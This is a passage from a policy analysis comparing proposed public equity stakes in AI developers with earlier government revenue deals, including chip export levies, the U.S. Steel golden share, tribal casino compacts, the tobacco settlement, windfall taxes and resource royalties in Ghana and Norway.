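Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a "PR stunt" to make the public feel included in the boom while AI threatened their jobs. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, had already criticised the April paper on similar grounds. The April paper proposed auditing and incident reporting, but OpenAI had lobbied California's governor to veto SB 1047, a 2024 bill that contained both. Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have objected mainly to a state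 regulating AI. If so, its lobbying is at least as consistent with wanting preemption as with running a publicity campaign.

Anthropic's fund raises the same suspicion. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, reports that the pledge came ahead of a record stock market listing, as public hostility to AI was growing. But 5% of the company was worth $75 billion at the offering price, which would be a lot to spend on publicity. The pledge is also hard to explain as payment for a regulatory concession, because Anthropic's plan gives the government nothing. A company can apparently promise a stake this large for its reputation or its beliefs, so the lack of a stated concession in OpenAI's offer is weaker evidence of a hidden one than it seemed in July.

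Altman may believe in public ownership and also hope that it will make Washington friendlier. OpenAI's next steps may show which motive is stronger. It has had the benefit of the voluntary accord since September without handing over any shares, so generosity will seem a more likely motive if it transfers the 5% now. The insurance explanation will be much more convincing if OpenAI loses interest while political pressure is low and regains it when another model is blocked.

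## Earlier deals in which payment secured permission or protection

No frontier AI developer is known to have given a government a fixed percentage in exchange for a regulatory concession, but chipmakers, casino-owning tribes and cigarette companies have all faced such deals. The chip deals are the closest to AI, and they have brought in much less money than the announcements suggested.

### Nvidia, AMD and the 15%

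In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences to export two AI chips to China, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and AMD took a charge of about $800 million. In August the government began granting licences, and officials announced they expected 15% of the revenue. Reporters wrote at the time that both companies had agreed to pay.

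No rule required the payment. White House spokeswoman Karoline Leavitt said the legality and mechanics were still being "ironed out" and that the arrangement might extend to other companies (Tom's Hardware). Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief told investors that the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had published no regulation. According to Fortune (2025), the company also warned that any such request could lead to lawsuits, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already presenting the deal as a model for other exporters.

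Nvidia's general counsel, Timothy Teter, told congressional investigators under oath on 2 December 2026 that the company had shipped very few of the chips and "didn't pay any 15 percent" on them (Gooding, *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*). Teter said he had told the administration that no statute or regulation supported the charge. The Export Control Reform Act bars fees for considering a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The State Department charges arms manufacturers a yearly fee, but Congress authorised it and the amount does not depend on what they sell.

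This is Nvidia's own account, and the company has reason to deny paying an unlawful fee. But the testimony was under oath and is consistent with what Nvidia had been telling investors since August 2025. The amount at stake was also small. Nvidia reported about $60 million of H20 revenue under the licences, and 15% of that is about $9 million.

AMD sold more, with about $390 million of MI308 revenue from China in the fourth quarter of 2025. A 15% payment on that revenue would have been about $59 million, but it is unclear whether the company paid. AMD's annual report describes the same official expectation and lack of a regulation.

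### The 25% on more powerful chips

The next deal had a firmer legal basis. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the sales. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that Trump had asked for 50%, and that Huang had suggested 15% but accepted when Trump decided on 25%.

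The government then needed a way to collect the money without charging for a licence. On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would consider applications to export the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China case by case. The next day Trump imposed a 25% import tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports for national security reasons. The Federal Register published the proclamation as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026).

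Nvidia owes an import tariff on chips bound for China because they enter the United States on the way. A factory in Taiwan makes the chips, and the export licence requires an inspection in the United States before they go to China, so the tariff is due when they arrive for inspection. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that the tariff covers only a narrow group of chips not intended for use in the United States. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they later export, which would have meant this tariff raised almost no money, but EY (2026) notes that the proclamation rules out such refunds.

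The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* treats the licence rule and the tariff as a single arrangement. Critics at Lawfare, a legal affairs site, call the arrangement illegal because it still makes a company pay for a licence, whatever the government calls the payment. Unlike the 15% payment, the tariff gives customs officers something to enforce, whatever the courts decide.

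Even so, little money has come in, because China restricted purchases of both chips. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress of only "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China then let in limited numbers for ByteDance and Tencent, but that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia disclosed that H200 shipments under the licences made up less than 1% of its data centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. That revenue was $89 billion, according to Nvidia's earnings release (2026), so the shipments brought in less than $890 million, which limits how large the payments for that quarter could be.

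| Chip | Rate | Sales under the licences | Payment at that rate | Payment made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 15% | About $60 million | About $9 million | None, according to Nvidia |
| AMD MI308 | 15% | About $390 million in the fourth quarter of 2025 | About $59 million | Unclear |
| Nvidia H200 | 25% | Less than $890 million in the quarter to July 2026 | Less than $223 million | Tariff owed on import; total unclear |

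The last payment figure assumes that the declared customs value is close to the sale price. If the declared value is lower, the tariff payment is also lower.

By November the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s. At an assumed $25,000 each, the sales would total $14.5 billion and the tariff would raise about $3.6 billion. Nvidia does not seem to expect these sales soon. Its outlook for the following quarter included no revenue from data centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

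Either party could refuse the deal, Nvidia by giving up the sales and Washington by withholding the licence. China's government was not a party to it but could still make the licence almost worthless. An AI developer that paid the White House for preemption would run a similar risk, since Congress might never pass the law. Nvidia at least owes nothing on chips it cannot sell, because it pays a percentage of sales. A developer that handed over shares in advance would lose them even if the law never passed.

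The 25% tariff rate came from negotiation, and Nvidia could still have profited at a much higher rate. Overall, the company keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after direct production costs. If H200s are similar, a 25% tariff leaves about 50 cents, and a 50% tariff would have left about 25. Without a licence, Nvidia earns nothing from these customers. It has been unable to pass any of the tariff on to them, so its shareholders bear the cost.

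Neither percentage measures the possible harm from stronger Chinese AI, which the controls exist to prevent. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, warned in August 2025 that the 15% deal could give the government a reason to approve sensitive exports, as Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. The payments have probably been too small to have that effect so far, but they could grow. Huang estimated that the Chinese market Nvidia had left behind was worth about $100 billion a year, and 25% of that would be $25 billion. He also said Nvidia would "of course comply" with a request for the same 25% on Blackwell, a still more powerful generation of chips.

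The government could still seek more from a company that had already paid. In December 2026, Trump said he had also thought about taking an equity stake in Nvidia.

### U.S. Steel's golden share and the Intel stake

In June 2025 the Japanese company Nippon Steel got permission to buy U.S. Steel for about $14 billion, and the US government got a golden share, which lets its holder block certain decisions however small its stake. The government's one share pays no dividend, but it lets the president appoint one director and block U.S. Steel from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, shifting jobs or production abroad, cutting promised investment or closing plants before agreed dates. Nippon separately promised to invest about $11 billion in U.S. Steel by 2028, but that money goes into the company's own plants, not a public fund.

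The legal basis was the president's power to block foreign takeovers that threaten national security. President Joe Biden had used it to block this purchase in January 2025. If the purchase had failed for lack of approval, Nippon would have owed U.S. Steel a $565 million fee. The government had much less to lose from a refusal, which helps explain how it obtained such broad powers.

It soon used them, after U.S. Steel planned in September 2025 to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company's chief executive that Trump would block the plan, and U.S. Steel dropped it. The company had intended to keep paying the workers, so the dispute was about whether the plant would keep operating.

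The timing favoured the government, as in Vernon's obsolescing bargain, because Nippon had already spent its $14 billion and could not easily undo the purchase, while the government kept its veto. But the government could not easily withdraw its permission once the purchase had closed. Most regulatory concessions to an AI company would be easier to withdraw.

Intel's case is different because the government paid for its shares. In August 2025 it agreed to buy 433.3 million new shares, about 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion. The money came from chip manufacturing grants already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out. The price was $20.47 a share, about 17% below the $24.80 closing price on the day of the agreement. Selling new shares at a discount diluted Intel's other shareholders, but the company got the cash sooner and with fewer conditions, since the deal removed terms that would have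 let the government reclaim grants or share in profits.

The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share within five years, but only if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip manufacturing business. This right gave Intel a reason to keep the factories without giving officials a direct veto over them.

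About two weeks before the deal, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign. Intel may have agreed partly to relieve that pressure, but this is an inference. In the documented exchange, Intel received public money for its shares, so the deal is a poor precedent for a developer that hands over shares and receives no money.

### Tribal casinos

The United States has a much longer legal record of judging whether a government has given enough in return for a share of revenue. Native American tribes are governments, and states generally cannot tax their casinos. After the Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that California could not apply its gambling rules on tribal land, Congress passed the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act of 1988. A tribe that wants slot machines or most other casino games must normally negotiate a compact, an agreement with its state that the US Interior Department reviews.

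The act does not let a state demand a tax or fee as the price of a compact, apart from the cost of regulating the casino. But the Interior Department and the courts have accepted revenue sharing if the state offers something valuable that it does not already owe the tribe. The department asks two main questions:

- Has the state offered a meaningful concession that it had no duty to negotiate over?
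- Is the concession worth enough to the tribe to justify the payments?

Rules issued in 2024 also require the tribe to remain the main beneficiary of the gambling. The usual concession is exclusivity, a promise that the state will not let other businesses offer the same games. If the state breaks the promise, the tribe's payments normally fall or stop.

Either the tribe or the state can refuse a compact, but the state has had more bargaining power since 1996, when the Supreme Court ruled that tribes could not sue a state for negotiating in bad faith without the state's consent. The Interior Department can also reject a compact that both sides have signed. No outside body would have the power to reject a stake agreed between an AI company and the White House.

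#### Connecticut's 25%

The Mashantucket Pequot tribe opened the Foxwoods casino in Connecticut in 1992 without slot machines, because the state disputed its right to have them. In 1993 the state agreed to allow the machines and to bar competitors from operating them. In return, the tribe agreed to pay 25% of its slot revenue (the money players bet minus what they win back). When the Mohegan tribe was about to open a second casino, the Pequots had to agree to give up part of their exclusivity. Both tribes have since paid 25%, so neither benefits from the state's promise at the other's expense.

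This is a revenue contribution, and its cost depends heavily on the casino's margin. Suppose running the slot machines always costs 40% of slot revenue. The tribe then keeps 60 cents of each dollar without the payment and 35 cents with it, so it comes out ahead only if exclusivity raises slot revenue by at least 71%. If costs were 10%, a rise of about 38% would be enough. The Pequots could not operate slots at all without settling the dispute, so the deal was probably worth far more to them than either threshold required.

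Connecticut received about $430 million from the two tribes in fiscal year 2007 and about $270 million ten years later, as new casinos in nearby states took customers. The state had kept its promise to the tribes, but it had no control over casinos in New York or Massachusetts. Because the payments fell along with the value of the concession, they protected the tribes better than a fixed sum would have.

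The state also risked losing this income if it allowed other casinos. When the casino company MGM proposed a $675 million casino in Bridgeport in 2017, legislators had to weigh the taxes it would pay against the tribal payments the state could lose. They never approved it. Legislators openly discussed this risk, but it may not have been decisive, because the tribes and their employees also had political influence.

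The original deal left a gap because its drafters had not planned for online gambling on mobile phones. In 2021 the state and the tribes agreed on new terms, including an 18% charge on online casino revenue that would rise to 20% after five years. An agreement with AI developers that defined its concession by today's models or computing thresholds would probably need revising much sooner.

#### The Rincon ruling

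California tried to sell the Rincon Band of Luiseño Indians something the band already had. The band had 1,600 slot machines and wanted more, and the state offered 900 more in return for payments into its general fund, which it can spend on anything. According to figures before the court, the expansion would have brought the state about $38 million a year and the band less than $2 million.

California argued that it was also offering exclusivity. But voters had already amended the state constitution in 2000 to allow casino games only on tribal land, and the band had given something in return for that exclusivity in an earlier compact. In 2010 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that California could not use the existing exclusivity to justify a new demand. It found that the state had tried to impose a tax and had therefore not negotiated in good faith. The Supreme Court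 declined to hear the state's appeal in 2011.

The court compared what the state demanded with what was new in the offer. It did not object to revenue sharing as such or set a maximum percentage. The same comparison would make it hard to sell lighter regulation to AI developers, because they have had a form of recognised self-regulation since the September accord. A promise to continue it would be valuable to them only if they expected to lose it.

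Tribal compacts are an imperfect precedent for AI deals. The Interior Department's test of whether a tribe gets enough exists to protect tribes from states with more bargaining power, and Congress has passed no similar rule for AI companies. The problem in AI deals may often be the reverse, that officials grant a valuable concession for too little in return. A review of an AI deal would also have to consider whether the public gets enough.

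### The tobacco settlement

Cigarette companies first sought legal protection from Congress in exchange for payments. By 1997, dozens of states were suing them to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. In June of that year, the companies agreed with a group of state attorneys general to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years. In return, Congress would have protected them from class actions, in which many people sue together, and from punitive damages for past conduct. It would also have limited how much they could lose in court each year.

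Only Congress could grant this protection, and its members rewrote the deal. Senator John McCain's bill raised the payments to about $516 billion and left out much of the protection. The companies withdrew their support in April 1998, and the bill failed in the Senate in June. This is perhaps the most useful part of the history for an AI company interested in preemption, because members of Congress treated an offer made elsewhere as a starting point for demanding more money in return for less protection.

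In November 1998 the four largest tobacco manufacturers settled for less, signing the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. The other four states had already settled separately. The companies agreed to pay an estimated $206 billion through 2025 and to continue paying indefinitely. They also accepted limits on marketing, including a ban on cartoon characters and most outdoor advertising. In return, the states gave up their past claims and many future ones over the cost of smoking, though individual smokers could still sue.

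Any state could have refused the deal and gone to trial, and the companies could have kept fighting. Going to court was risky for both sides, because the states' legal theory was largely untested and a company that lost repeatedly could have gone bankrupt.

#### Who bore the cost

The companies divide the yearly payment by market share. It rises with inflation and falls when they ship fewer cigarettes, so it works much like a tax on each pack. Smokers paid most of the bill, because the biggest manufacturers raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack when they signed the settlement. On roughly 20 billion packs a year, that is about $9 billion, more than the companies then owed the states each year.

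The companies could raise prices together because nearly all their competitors were making similar payments. If AI developers all had to contribute a share of revenue and raised prices in the same way, customers would pay for a concession that mainly benefits shareholders. A transfer of existing shares would be harder to pass on to customers because it does not raise the cost of each additional sale.

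#### Companies outside the deal

Small manufacturers that had not signed made no settlement payments, so they could undercut the higher prices. Their market share grew from less than 1% in 1997 to around 8% by 2003. They still faced possible lawsuits, but a small company could pay out its profits and close before a state won a judgment.

The settlement addressed this in two ways. Small companies that joined within 90 days paid only on sales above roughly their old market share. For companies that stayed out, states passed escrow laws requiring a deposit for each cigarette sold, which reached about 38 cents a pack in 2007, before adjusting for inflation. The money remained the company's property and earned interest, but for 25 years the company could withdraw the deposit only to pay a state's claim.

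States had a strong incentive to pass and enforce these laws. If the participating companies lost more than two percentage points of market share, and an economic consultant found the settlement to be a significant cause, their payments could fall by 3% for each point beyond the second. A loss of seven points would cut the payments by 15%. States that had an escrow law and enforced it diligently were exempt, and their share of the cut fell on the other states, any of which could lose its whole payment for the year.

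An expensive mistake in the escrow laws let an outside company reclaim any deposit above the state's usual share of what the company would have paid nationally under the settlement. If a state received 2% of all settlement payments, a company that sold all its cigarettes there could reclaim about 98% of its deposits. Some companies therefore concentrated their sales in a few states, and legislatures spent much of the next decade removing the refund.

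In 2013, arbitrators ruling on payments for 2003 cigarette sales found that six states, including Pennsylvania and Missouri, had not enforced their laws diligently enough. Small manufacturers also sued, arguing that the arrangement protected a cartel of large companies. Federal appeals courts mostly upheld the laws, but the complaint had some economic merit, because the states were using their power to reduce price competition for the companies that paid them.

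Congress could similarly make AI developers deposit money against future harm if they refused to contribute. The tobacco deposits worked because each cigarette could be counted and carried a state tax. A developer that lets people download its model for free has no sales to count, so a deposit would have to be based on something else, such as the computing used in training.

#### States that needed the money

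States soon treated the settlement money as ordinary budget income. The US Government Accountability Office found that from 2000 to 2005 states assigned about 30% of the money to health care and 23% to closing budget gaps, but less than 4% to reducing tobacco use. Many states also sold bonds backed by future payments, so they spent the money years before it arrived.

This dependence affected a court case in 2003, when an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading buyers of "light" cigarettes and required a $12 billion bond before the company could appeal. Philip Morris warned that it might go bankrupt and miss a $2.6 billion payment to the states. The attorneys general of more than 30 states, whose offices had sued the industry a few years before, asked for a smaller bond. The judge reduced it by almost half, and the Illinois Supreme Court later threw out the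 award.

The states acted on their direct financial interest in Philip Morris's survival. A lower bond may have been reasonable anyway, since a company should be able to appeal without going bankrupt first.

The states were unreliable allies of the industry despite depending on its payments. Many raised cigarette taxes repeatedly after 1998, even though fewer sales meant smaller settlement payments, because the new tax usually brought in more than they lost. The settlement also didn't protect the companies against federal action. The Justice Department sued them in 1999, less than a year after the settlement, and a judge found in 2006 that they had deceived the public for decades. In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes.

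## How the schemes compare with windfall taxes and resource royalties

Governments usually take a share of high profits without a bargain like the casino compacts or the tobacco settlement. They tax the profits, charge for the resource that produced them, or own part of the business. Countries that produce oil and minerals have done all three for decades, and their results suggest how much a stake in AI developers might raise and how investors would react.

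### Economic rent

Economic rent is profit above what investors need to keep their money in its present use. Suppose investors need a return of 10% a year to build a data centre, and it earns 25%. The first 10 points are a normal return and the other 15 are rent. If a tax takes 10 points, the investors earn 15% and still build, but if it takes 17 points, they earn only 8% and put their money elsewhere.

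Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, favour heavy taxes on rent wherever a government can identify it. Rent often comes from something rivals can't reproduce, such as city land, radio spectrum or a unique dataset. But a very high profit may be the reward for taking a large risk rather than rent, and a company's accounts don't show which it is.

Timing adds to the difficulty, as in Vernon's obsolescing bargain. Once a data centre is built, a government could tax away most of its profit without causing it to close, but investors deciding whether to build the next one would expect the same treatment.

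### A profits tax that works like a shareholding

In 1948 the economist E. Cary Brown showed that a profits tax can have the same effect as a shareholding if companies can deduct investment immediately and the government refunds the tax value of losses. At a tax rate of t, the government then receives a fraction t of every gain and bears the same fraction of every loss, as a non-voting partner with that share of the business would.

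Suppose investors put $10 billion into each of ten AI developers. Nine fail and the tenth becomes worth $120 billion, so the investors gain $20 billion on their $100 billion.

| Arrangement | Public pays | Public receives | Investors' overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public share | Nothing | Nothing | Gain of $20 billion |
| Public buys 20% of all ten companies | $20 billion | $24 billion | Gain of $16 billion |
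| 20% profits tax, losses refunded | $18 billion | $22 billion | Gain of $16 billion |
| 20% profits tax, no refunds | Nothing | $22 billion | Loss of $2 billion |
| Free 20% stake in the successful company | Nothing | $24 billion | Loss of $4 billion |

The public gains $4 billion whether it buys the shares or taxes profits and refunds a share of losses. In both cases the investors have in effect put up only $80 billion, so their return is still 20%. Without refunds, the same tax rate takes more from the one successful company than the investors gained on all ten, and they would not have invested if they had expected this. The successful company's $110 billion profit looks like a windfall only if the losses on the other nine are ignored.

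A free stake costs investors the most because the public pays nothing toward the failures or the success. A 5% stake would be worth $6 billion and investors would still gain $14 billion, so a small free stake might deter very little investment even if everyone expected it.

Under Sanders's 50% levy, if a company paid for new projects from its own profits, the fund would bear half the cost as half-owner, much as in Brown's partnership. If the company sold new shares to pay for them instead, the fund would get an equal number of shares without paying.

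### A 5% stake and the 21% corporate tax

The US government already takes part of the profits of American AI companies through the 21% federal corporate tax. A public fund that owns 5% of a company's shares is entitled to 5% of what remains, which is 3.95% of the profit before tax. On a taxable profit of $10 billion, the tax is $2.1 billion and the fund's share is $395 million.

Congress could raise as much as a 5% stake would by increasing the tax rate on these companies from 21% to about 25%, and the public wouldn't have to wait for a dividend. The rate was 35% until the end of 2017. The cut to 21% reduced the government's share of profits by more than three times what the stake would add.

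A stake has some advantages over a higher tax rate. A later Congress could cut the rate, but the fund would keep its shares. The fund could also sell shares immediately at a price that reflects profits expected decades from now, while the tax raises nothing until a company has taxable profits.

The corporate tax only partly meets Brown's conditions. A company with a loss gets no refund but can deduct the loss from later profits, up to 80% of each year's taxable income. A start-up that fails has no later profits, so the government in effect pays little or nothing towards the cost of its research. Google can deduct its AI losses immediately from its advertising profits, so the government in effect pays 21% of the cost of its failed research.

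### Two windfall taxes

A windfall tax is an extra tax on profits that a government judges exceptionally high or unearned. The US windfall tax of 1980 was part of something close to an exchange. In 1979, President Jimmy Carter began lifting price controls on domestic oil, which would let producers charge far more for oil they had already found, and he asked Congress to tax the gain.

Despite its name, the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax applied to the price of oil, not to profits. Producers paid a percentage of the difference between the selling price and a base price that rose with inflation. With a base price of $15 and a selling price of $35, a large company paying the top rate of 70% owed $14 a barrel. The rate on newly discovered oil was much lower, to avoid discouraging exploration.

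Officials expected the US windfall profit tax on crude oil to raise $393 billion between 1980 and 1988. Salvatore Lazzari, an economist at the Congressional Research Service, found that it raised about $80 billion, and only about $40 billion after subtracting the income tax that companies saved by deducting it from their taxable income. The forecasts had assumed that oil prices would keep rising, but prices fell through the early 1980s and collapsed in 1986. Lazzari estimated that the tax reduced domestic production by between 1.2% and 8%. Congress repealed it in 1988, when it was raising almost nothing.

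Britain introduced its Energy Profits Levy in May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up gas prices. It began as an extra 25% tax on oil and gas producers' profits and was due to end in December 2025. The government raised the rate to 35% in 2023 and 38% in November 2024, and extended the levy three times, most recently to March 2030, according to *Oil and gas revenues* by the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official budget forecaster. The levy and the other taxes on these companies' profits now add up to a 78% rate.

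In November 2022, official forecasts had the levy raising around £40 billion by March 2028. It had raised about £11.5 billion by March 2026:

| Financial year | Receipts |
|---|---|
| 2022–23 | £2.6 billion |
| 2023–24 | £3.6 billion |
| 2024–25 | £2.9 billion |
| 2025–26 | £2.5 billion |

The first two figures come from HMRC's *Statistics of government revenues from UK oil and gas production September 2024* (2024), the third from HMRC (2025) and the last from RSM UK's *Higher oil price drives hike in fuel duty revenues* (2026). Revenues fell short mainly because gas became much cheaper than the forecasters had assumed. The forecast has since fallen further, from £10.8 billion over the next five years in spring 2025 to £8.5 billion over six years that November, according to *Offshore Industry*, a Treasury minister's written answer to Parliament (Tomlinson, 2025).

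The effect on investment is harder to measure. An industry body that was campaigning against the levy warned that the sector would lose almost 1,000 jobs a month, according to KeyFacts Energy's *North Sea Tax Revenues Plummet as Windfall Levy Backfires* (2025). Official forecasters expected the 2024 changes alone to reduce investment by about a quarter. North Sea production had been falling for two decades before the levy, and the government has also restricted new drilling, so the levy probably caused only part of the decline.

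In principle, even a 78% tax need not deter much investment, because producers can deduct nearly all their capital spending at once. The tax does more damage when the rate rises after a company invests but before it earns the profit. Suppose a company invested £100 million in 2021, when the total rate was 40%, and earned £150 million from it in 2025. After tax relief, the investment cost its owners £60 million. At the old rate they would have kept £90 million of the income and gained £30 million, but at 78% they keep only £33 million and lose £27 million.

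Fixing the share before companies invest avoids this problem, because they can decide which projects are worth doing on those terms. The British government has moved in that direction with a permanent successor to its present levy, which will charge 35% of revenue above set price thresholds once that levy ends (HMRC 2026). With an oil threshold of $90 a barrel, the figure in the original plan, a company selling at $110 would owe $7 a barrel. The Windfall Clause likewise fixes the share of AI profits in advance.

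Investors who paid for OpenAI's early research did so without knowing about Altman's 5% offer, but those who buy shares once the terms are public would account for it by paying a little less. These later investors would also want to know whether 5% was the final figure. The British levy, which has had three rates and four end dates since 2022, would give them reason to doubt it.

### Royalties and free stakes in Ghana

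A royalty is a payment to a resource's owner for each unit extracted, or as a share of its sale value. It is easy to collect but does not depend on the cost of extraction. If gold sells for $4,000 an ounce and an ounce costs $3,900 to mine, a 5% royalty of $200 makes mining it unprofitable. A tax on rent would take part of the $100 profit and leave the mine profitable.

Ghana, Africa's largest gold producer, charges royalties and corporate tax and also takes a free carried interest, an equity share in a project that the government doesn't pay for. ClientEarth explains that the state automatically gets 10% when it grants a mining right. This stake is the closest parallel to Altman's 5% among resource schemes.

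The free shares have usually been the least valuable of the three. Malden and Osei (2018), in *Ghana's Gold Mining Revenues*, report what the mining company Gold Fields paid the government in 2017:

- $60.5 million in corporate tax
- $36.9 million in royalties
- $5.9 million in dividends on the state's shares

The companies that reported their payments under Canadian law paid no dividends. Malden and Osei explain that a company can avoid paying dividends by spending its cash on expansion or by moving profits to related companies as debt payments. In 2018 Ghana's vice president, Mahamudu Bawumia, called the stakes "virtually useless" because they had earned almost nothing since 2012, according to Engineering News' *Ghana mulls shake-up of mining policy in bid to boost income*.

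Ghana's mining stakes have done better since. Publish What You Pay (2025) reports dividends of 1.03 billion cedis, about 70% of what the large mines paid in income tax on their employees' wages. Even so, the Ghana Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (GHEITI), a joint body of government, companies and civil society, has proposed exchanging the state's 10% stake for a share of the minerals, according to Norvan Reports' *GHEITI advocates for conversion of State's 10% carried interest in mining*. The equivalent in AI would be a right to some of a developer's computing capacity, which would be useful even if the company never paid a dividend.

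#### Stabilisation clauses

A stabilisation clause is a contract term that protects an investor from later changes in tax or regulation. Ghana's agreements usually fixed tax and royalty terms for 5 to 15 years in return for investments of about $300 million to $500 million, according to Reuters' *Ghana to scrap mining stability pacts, double royalties* (2026). The companies obtained this protection mainly by investing in their own mines, not by contributing to a fund.

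Ghana's government held a free 10% stake in Gold Fields' Ghanaian mines, and a 2016 agreement gave the company stable terms, with corporate tax at 32.5% and a royalty of 3% to 5%, depending on the gold price. Two other large producers, Newmont and AngloGold Ashanti, had stability agreements without giving the state a free 10% of their mines there.

The agreements were tested in 2026, when gold passed $5,000 an ounce. On 10 March Ghana replaced its flat 5% royalty with a scale that rises to 12% once gold reaches $4,500 an ounce. GHEITI (2026) notes that Gold Fields, AngloGold Ashanti and the Chinese company Zijin were exempt because their agreements were still in force. At a gold price of $4,500, a company on the new scale owes $540 an ounce, while Gold Fields owes at most $225 because of the clause it had bargained for.

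Newmont's agreement with Ghana expired in December 2025, and the government refused to renew it. The government plans to let the Gold Fields and AngloGold agreements lapse in 2027, but the state's free shares in Gold Fields' mines have no end date. Similarly, an AI developer that exchanged permanent shares for a ten-year promise would lose the promise after ten years, while the public fund would keep the shares.

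Mining companies in Ghana could still influence the new terms. The royalty scale started at 9% in the January draft but starts at 5% in the final version. The United States, China, Britain and other governments pressed Ghana to stop the increase, according to NTU (2026), though GHEITI denies that they made threats. Ghana also cut a separate levy on gold production from 3% to 1% (KPMG, 2026). An American AI developer in a dispute with the US government would have no foreign government to argue for it.

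In the autumn Ghana tried to go further with a draft bill that would have kept the free 10% and let the government demand a special share, also free, with a veto over some major transactions (MiningMX, *Ghana mining bill seeks wider state powers*, 2026). The draft also cut the maximum mining lease from 30 years to 15. After talks with the industry, the government agreed to allow 20 years (MiningMX, *Ghana to Revise Draft Mining Bill and Restore 20-Year Leases*, 2026).

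From 1986, Ghana's earlier royalty ranged from 3% to 12% depending on each mine's profitability, but GHEITI found that companies mostly paid 3% regardless of market conditions. The profit calculation was complicated and allowed generous deductions for investment. The new scale uses the world gold price, which mining companies can't change through their accounting. AI has no comparable price, so a contribution that rises with a company's success would probably have to depend on profits, revenue or share prices.

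### Norway's paid shares

Norway taxes oil profits at 78%, the same total rate as Britain, but its terms are much closer to Brown's. Since 2022 companies have deducted investment immediately from the profits subject to the main oil tax, and the state refunds that tax's share of their losses the following year. A company that drills a dry well therefore gets most of its money back.

The state has also held direct shares in many oil and gas fields, separately from its national oil company, since 1985. Unlike Ghana, it pays its full share of the costs. These holdings brought in about 220 billion kroner ($20 billion) in 2024. The state also owns 67% of Equinor, the former national oil company, whose other shares trade publicly.

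The Norwegian state pays its share of a field's costs like any other partner, so its stake does not make the field less attractive to other investors. This also exposes the public to losses. If the US government held 5% of Anthropic's business on Norwegian terms, it would owe 5% of the $895 billion the company has committed to spend, or about $45 billion. Under Altman's offer, the public would pay nothing, which is safer for taxpayers but harder on the other shareholders.

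### Whether AI is a public resource

Ghana and Norway can charge for oil and gold because the state owns them. Sanders makes a similar claim about AI, arguing that developers built it from humanity's collective knowledge. Oil has a legal owner, a fixed location and a limited stock, and AI differs in all three respects.

The most serious difficulty for the fairness argument is that nobody legally owns human knowledge as a whole. Ghana's constitution, by contrast, vests minerals in the president on behalf of the people, so a royalty is the price of something the public is selling. Much of the text that developers used belongs to particular authors, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) notes that many of them neither agreed to its use nor were paid. If the public's claim rests on these authors' work, they should be paid first. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5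 billion over pirated books, although the court in that case had held that training on books could be fair use.

Other authors wrote work that is now out of copyright, or wrote online without expecting payment. The argument for a general public claim is stronger for these authors, because nobody could find and pay each of them. But many live outside the United States, so the argument supports a worldwide fund better than one that pays only Americans. It could also apply to search engines, publishers and universities, which all make money from knowledge they did not create.

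A limited stock also matters to fairness, because the public loses each barrel of oil that a company burns. A book is still available after a model has learned from it, so its author loses mainly if the model's output later replaces paid work. That is a reason to compensate people whom AI displaces, whether or not their writing was in the training data.

Location matters mainly because it affects how easily a state can collect the money. An oil company can't move an oilfield to a country with lower royalties, but an AI developer can hold its intellectual property abroad or serve customers from foreign data centres. Equity in the parent company partly solves this, because it covers profits from every country. A state that owns a resource can also refuse access to it, as Ghana can by withholding a mining lease, but no government can take back the text that developers have already used.

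*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that when AI makes a discovery with publicly funded computing or data, part of the licensing royalties should go back into public computing. This narrower claim is easier to defend because the public would have supplied something specific and could set the price in advance. It would support royalties on particular discoveries, but not a claim to 5% or 50% of a whole company.

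Economic rent is another reason for a government to tax AI companies, and it does not depend on where the training data came from. If a few developers earn far more than they needed to justify their investment, the public can take some of the excess without losing the technology. Unlike the claim based on collective knowledge, this argument also limits the percentage the public can take.

### Research on AI taxes in 2026

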